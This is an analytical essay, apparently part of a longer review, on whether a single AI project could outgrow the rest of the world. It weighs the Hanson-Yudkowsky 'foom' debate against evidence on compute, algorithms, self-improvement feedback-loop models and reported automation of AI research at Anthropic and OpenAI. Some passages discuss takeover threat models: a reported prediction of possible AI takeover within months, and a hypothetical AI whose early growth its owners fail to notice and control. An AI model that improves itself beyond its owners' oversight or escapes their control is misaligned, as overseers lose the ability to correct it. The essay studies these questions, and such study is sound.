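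The judgment about learned content is the most disputed. The reviewer noted that researchers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another, and can average the internal numbers of two image generators to get a sensible blend. Commenters replied that transferring learned content between two language models was nearly impossible. Others cited work that had done it by averaging, but only with models that shared a starting point and the early part of their training. Developers constantly adapt general models to particular tasks, but Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) found that using an old model to help train a new one was unlikely to add more than a modest amount of ability.

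Yudkowsky was partly right about separately trained networks, because their internal concepts don't transfer easily. But he overlooked a cruder method, training one model on text that another has written. English text can carry information about apples from one model to another even if the two have different internal concepts of an apple. By 2023 hobbyists were using GPT-4's answers to improve much smaller models.

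Hanson's win on shared improvements looks safer. A better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text, and any laboratory that learns of the change can try it. One commenter thought the reviewer had misread Yudkowsky, who may have meant an AI's improvements to its own way of thinking rather than researchers' improvements to a design. If so, the evidence up to 2023 does little to test his claim, because AIs were not yet making such changes to themselves.

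The reviewer left other questions open. Language models seemed to slightly favour Hanson's view that human content matters more than architecture, provided they are a better guide to future AI than AlphaGo Zero. The claim that simple architectures generalise well would have favoured Yudkowsky if he had clearly made it. Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had probably done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

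Commenters scored it in several other ways. One thought Yudkowsky came off better because his mistakes seemed fixable, and did not know how to defend Hanson's position. Another suspected that the predictions had never been real forecasts, because people could still argue this much about them afterwards. A third gave Yudkowsky the clear advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson the clear advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This commenter would also have given Yudkowsky the point on learned content, which the reviewer gave to Hanson, and given Hanson the point on human content, which the reviewer left open.

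The third commenter's division is the most useful for judging the 2014 post. Under this division, Hanson's errors are in his account of what intelligence is made of, and his successes are in his account of how an AI industry would work.

### Algorithms, computing power and the size of insights

In the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as clever as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson thought AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson on this point, largely because of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that people usually treat as the start of deep learning's rise. Its main techniques already existed, but its makers added code that ran on graphics chips, so they could train a far larger network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020 the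 computing power in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

The details give less support to Hanson's own premise about cheap hardware. By one commenter's figures, the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold over those eight years, while the price of computing power fell by a factor of less than 44. Spending per run must therefore have risen more than 200-fold. Everyone benefits from cheaper chips, but only a rich project can spend 200 times as much, so this kind of growth helps a few leaders more than Hanson's premise suggests.

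The same commenter estimated a 44-fold gain from better algorithms, based on the drop in computation needed to match AlexNet. Another objected that this was one narrow measure and should not be taken to represent algorithms in general. Others suggested that if modern chips had been sent back to 2008, researchers might still have needed many years to invent today's methods, whereas the transformer paper might have got them a long way on the machines they had. The reviewer asked in reply for one important AI method that had worked without large amounts of computing power.

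Later evidence points to a larger role for algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given level of ability needs roughly a sixth as much computation a year later. That is faster than the fourfold annual growth in computing power between 2012 and 2020, though the periods differ. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

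Both statements can be true, because researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. The review's fifth call now looks less secure for Hanson than it did in 2023, but Yudkowsky's basement scenario has not become more plausible. A processor doing two billion operations a second would need about 1.6 billion years to do 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky's guess about the desktop was about running a mind, not training one, and by 2023 people could run small language models on a laptop. But those models were much weaker than the best ones, and the laptop could not have trained them.

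It is harder to tell whether the algorithmic gains came from a few insights or from many. A sixfold improvement could come from one discovery or from about 180 refinements of 1% each. The 2023 review leans towards many, partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter disagreed and expected someone to match GPT-4 soon with a simple program that differed from GPT-3 by at most two new ideas. In the commenter's view, the first system to do something new is full of clumsy fixes that later prove unnecessary.

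Hanson expects many small insights and a few large ones. The transformer was one of the large ones, and it fits his description as well as it fits Yudkowsky's guess of about ten. The two views differ over what follows such an insight. The transformer idea was public, and making it work at scale took much engineering, so its discovery did not by itself put one team far ahead of the rest.

### "In centuries"

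In his 2014 post, Hanson wrote that software may come to rival human abilities "in centuries". He based such estimates on how much progress AI researchers thought their own fields had made, and assumed that progress would continue at about the same rate. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He compared innovation to the history of locomotives, whose best speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly, with few big jumps. He thought AlphaGo was a bigger jump than most, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

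Seven years later that forecast looks badly wrong. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. Hanson had written in 2014 that people were bad at making software that makes more software.

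Hanson could reply that doing a task is different from holding a job. In 2019 he asked for a record of how quickly American jobs were being automated, and such a record would probably show slower change. But his forecast failed because it relied on an assumption that matters to the rest of his argument, that machines would have to master the economy's tasks more or less one at a time. This made the average rate of past progress seem a good guide to the future. Language models instead improved at many tasks at once, and several companies were building them.

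## Can one project outgrow the rest? The takeoff debate after Hanson's post

In March 2016, after the original AlphaGo's success, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that progress in Go had confirmed his predictions from the foom debate. Hanson discussed this with him there, then described the evidence that would change his mind in *How Different AGI Software?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that a firm can do well with a small team that keeps its work secret, because one innovation sometimes makes a big difference to one product. A nation that stopped sharing ideas with other nations would hurt itself a lot, because its wealth depends on a great many innovations, none of which matters much by itself. He thought an AI that could do almost all the mental work in an economy would have a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's, so he expected it to come from many teams in many firms,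 with no team far ahead of the others.

In Hanson's view, people who expect foom think AI software will break this pattern because small teams will make much larger and more general innovations than usual. He asked them to support this with data by collecting a large set of software projects and checking whether some group of AI programs had gained from unusually big, general improvements. The statistics could then be used to roughly estimate the chance that one small team ends up with a large share of the world's AI. Hanson did not put that chance at zero, but he thought foom had received more attention than its importance justified.

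A commenter pointed to a small example of such data, for a program that plays the board game Arimaa. Over a year, changes to the program raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by about 400 points. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. Two changes would thus account for about 40% of the gain, which is lumpier than Hanson's description suggests. But data on one game can't show whether an innovation is general.

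Hanson restated his position in a 2023 post, which Liron Shapira quotes at length in his reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Hanson now expected the next economic transition to last about a decade, longer than he had once thought, and to begin sometime in the next few centuries. He argued that foom would require one small AI venture to find an extremely potent innovation and keep every other venture from using it during the explosion. The resulting system would also have to manage its own enormous internal coordination problems and be an agent with its own goals, not just a tool.

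Shapira, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, answered that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch and would easily coordinate itself. A commenter objected that a single dominant AI exists only after foom, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. The AI's intelligence also can't explain how the venture got ahead of its rivals, which was Hanson's question.

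Shapira had a better case against Hanson's use of past growth. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity, people would work out the effects of the explosion, not consult the usual length of economic transitions. Shapira saw no rule for deciding when such trends apply. This is a problem for Hanson's dates and growth rates, but his question about rivals does not rely on them.

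### From foom to feedback loops

In his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the debate in more measurable terms. His test, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, Christiano calls the takeoff slow, even though output would grow by about 19% a year during the four-year doubling and by 100% during the one-year doubling.

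The test measures the output of the whole world, so the result could be the same whether the growth came from one project or a thousand. It is still relevant to Hanson's question, because in a slow takeoff any project that tried to outgrow the rest would face rivals who had already been using powerful AI for years, while in a fast one it might not.

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. If the economy followed such progress quickly, there might be no time for a four-year doubling first. However, an AI takeover need not begin in a single project.

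By then much of the debate was about whether automated AI research could feed on itself. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, modelled a loop in which AI does all the research and only the software improves. Each doubling of cumulative research effort yields r doublings of software quality. To double quality, the total effort to date must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the extra effort needed grows by the same factor each time. But each doubling of quality also doubles the amount of AI labour that the same computers can supply. So each doubling takes

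2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. In the table, the last column is an illustration that assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling of quality takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 12 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 3 years |

The threshold is at r = 1, but progress just above it is fairly gradual. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes three years, which would give rivals some time to respond. But each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the model quality becomes infinite after a little over four and a half years.

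Nobody takes the infinity literally. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a later Forethought paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, even growth that merely heads towards it is harder to reach than such models suggest. Ord writes the loop as

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is the AI's efficiency, C is the computing power devoted to research, and δ is a constant for research productivity. If researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, λ is below 1. The faster ideas get harder to find, the larger β is. With C fixed, growth runs away if λ is greater than β. (When λ is 1, this is the same model as before, with r = 1/β.)

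Ord's main objection concerns generation time, which is how long it takes to build a successor. In the r = 1.2 example, the seventeenth doubling takes less than a month. If building a successor still took a month, each generation could make a bigger jump than the last, and growth could stay faster than exponential. But it could not approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrank towards zero. Ord also describes intermediate growth, such as dA/dt = A·log A, which eventually outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. However, these models cover only efficiency. AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so Ord regards the models as something of a lower bound.

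Computing power may be a tighter limit. However many AI researchers a laboratory can run, they need chips to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the pace of discovery then takes four times the labour. Under those assumptions, each doubling in the r = 1.2 case takes about 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. The objection weakens if better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, or if the laboratory can keep buying chips.

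Even a very strong loop need not be local, since these equations, like Bostrom's, have no term for competitors. But Ord points out that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If the rival follows the same path three months later, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good when quality doubles every six months, and eight times as good when it doubles every month. This is essentially Bostrom's argument about lead times, and it assumes that the delay stays the same. Hanson's claim about sharing implies that rivals would shorten the delay by learning from the leader.

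### How far ahead can a laboratory get?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, uses the full automation of research at the leading AI laboratories as its central example of the software loop. Some of that automation has already happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the best model as they would have without AI.

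METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, had a small team at Anthropic for eleven weeks to try to measure how much AI was speeding up improvement in the company's models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The speedup estimate is uncertain, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks.

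AI must more than double the researchers' speed to have this effect. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, puts the required speedup at perhaps tenfold. A model's ability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms, so if compute is growing no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. She squares this to allow for the limits on experiments, which gives four to nine times as much labour, then rounds up because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a twelvefold gain.

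These are gains over Anthropic's own past, but Hanson's argument is about gains over everyone else. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the drop may not mean that Anthropic is leaving its rivals behind.

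Hanson's point that a single project starts with a tiny share of the world's resources is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2014. GovAI counts only thousands of people working on frontier AI research and thinks automation could add the equivalent of millions more. A company employing a tenth of these researchers would need just over three doublings to match the other nine tenths, whereas a project with a millionth of the world's resources would need twenty to match the rest. The company would then lead AI research but still be far from outproducing the world. Other companies might grow too. FAI, an American think tank, predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would rise from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

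AI companies' revenue has also been growing unusually fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Tenfold growth means doubling every 3.6 months, about fifty times as fast as the world economy. Revenue is a poor measure of the capacity to innovate, and no company can sustain that rate for long. Still, one project, Anthropic, has been growing much faster than both the economy and its nearest rival, and it has done so by selling access to its work, as Hanson expected successful projects to do.

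It is less clear whether outsiders gain nearly as much from that work. Anyone who pays for Claude can use it to write software, including software for a competing AI. The best downloadable models trail the leading ones by only months, so the leaders' knowledge does not stay exclusive for long. All this favours Hanson's view, as did the record up to 2023 of improvements spreading between projects.

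But the laboratories do not sell everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much easier to see when its unreleased models are included. Adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The company's researchers therefore have better tools than its customers, at least for a while. There are also signs that self-improvement is starting to take priority over sales. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing the technologist Ramez Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reports second-hand that Noam Brown of OpenAI said OpenAI ranks AI research by AI above making models that sell.

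Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This counts against Hanson's expectation that projects will mostly share, since the company evidently thinks its methods are worth hiding. But it also supports him in a way, because the secrets would be worth hiding only if competitors could use them. In that case, Anthropic's advantage depends on secrecy, and would shrink if its staff changed jobs or its rivals made the same discoveries.

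Hanson's premise about outsiders thus seems roughly right over a couple of years but weaker over a few months. A lead of a few months is modest at the present pace, but it would matter much more if AI research sped up enough to fit several years of progress into those months.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The companies in this evidence are large and depend on vast numbers of chips, but Byrnes thinks a small project could still bypass them. He doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence and expects a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. He points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. The same brain design enabled people to invent both farming and computers. He argues that one AI design could likewise learn industrial design or robotics when it needs to, without separate research for each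 job.

He guesses that such an AI could learn from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics chip. Once it was doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and between zero and two years of calendar time. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that the takeoff would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement.

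This directly answers Hanson's question of how a small team could overtake the world. The team would not have to write thousands of modules or sell early versions to pay for chips. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but gives examples of simple ideas that people missed for years, including wheels on suitcases. Christiano usually replies that people would exploit easy sources of improvement earlier, while AI was still weak in other ways. Byrnes answers that something must then hold progress back after the AI becomes impressive, and he can't see what.

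Locality is also a problem for his scenario. He expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known, and he says the relevant researchers publish openly. The leader might then have only weeks before others caught up. That could be enough if a single training run went all the way to superintelligence, but the case for one winner would again depend on speed.

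Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, as evidence that a valuable idea can go undiscovered despite a large prize. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with Claude's help, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The example still shows that good ideas can be hard to find, but it now also suggests that language models may help find Byrnes's missing method, which would give the big laboratories a better chance of finding it first. Byrnes doubts that language models will contribute that much, and says he is concerned with what happens afterwards in any case.

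In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects today's methods to go much further. He gives a probability of at least 60% that an AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. The best systems still trailed human researchers on a test of improving small language models through further training, scoring 25% to 28% against the humans' 51%.

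Clark did not think that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he thought it might not need to. In his account, AI research advances mostly when researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Hanson also believes that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he concluded that innovation takes many teams. If AI can make the small improvements, one company with enough computers might do the work of those teams. Clark's essay also shows that many companies are trying to automate AI research. It mentions OpenAI, Anthropic and a startup called Recursive Superintelligence, which had raised $500 million for this purpose.

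Four months later Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expected very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises his reasons: AI could do only short pieces of the research process, each improvement added less speed than the last, and keeping up the pace took exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's November assessment made that claim harder to defend. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

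As Smith also recounts, Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite by comparing AI research with mathematics. In both, a system can check many of its answers and practise thousands of times, and in mathematics AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The comparison is reasonable for tasks like making code run faster, but less convincing for large experiments, which take time and chips however good the researcher is. If Naam is right, a single project can't pull far ahead of the rest by this route. None of these arguments depends on how many companies take part, so even if Patel is right, several projects might speed up together.

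Williams divides the optimists' position, which he calls the superintelligence perspective, into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and extent of these changes, not their direction. The three claims do not include a local explosion, so people can now accept all of them and still agree with Hanson about foom.

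Smith has come to doubt that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he said he was agnostic about whether it would happen and unsure how much it mattered in practice. He thought AI was already superhuman in many respects, and he expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. This is a good reason to worry less about the exact speed of takeoff. It is a weaker reason to set aside Hanson's question, because in 2040 it would still matter a great deal whether one company or many controlled such an AI.
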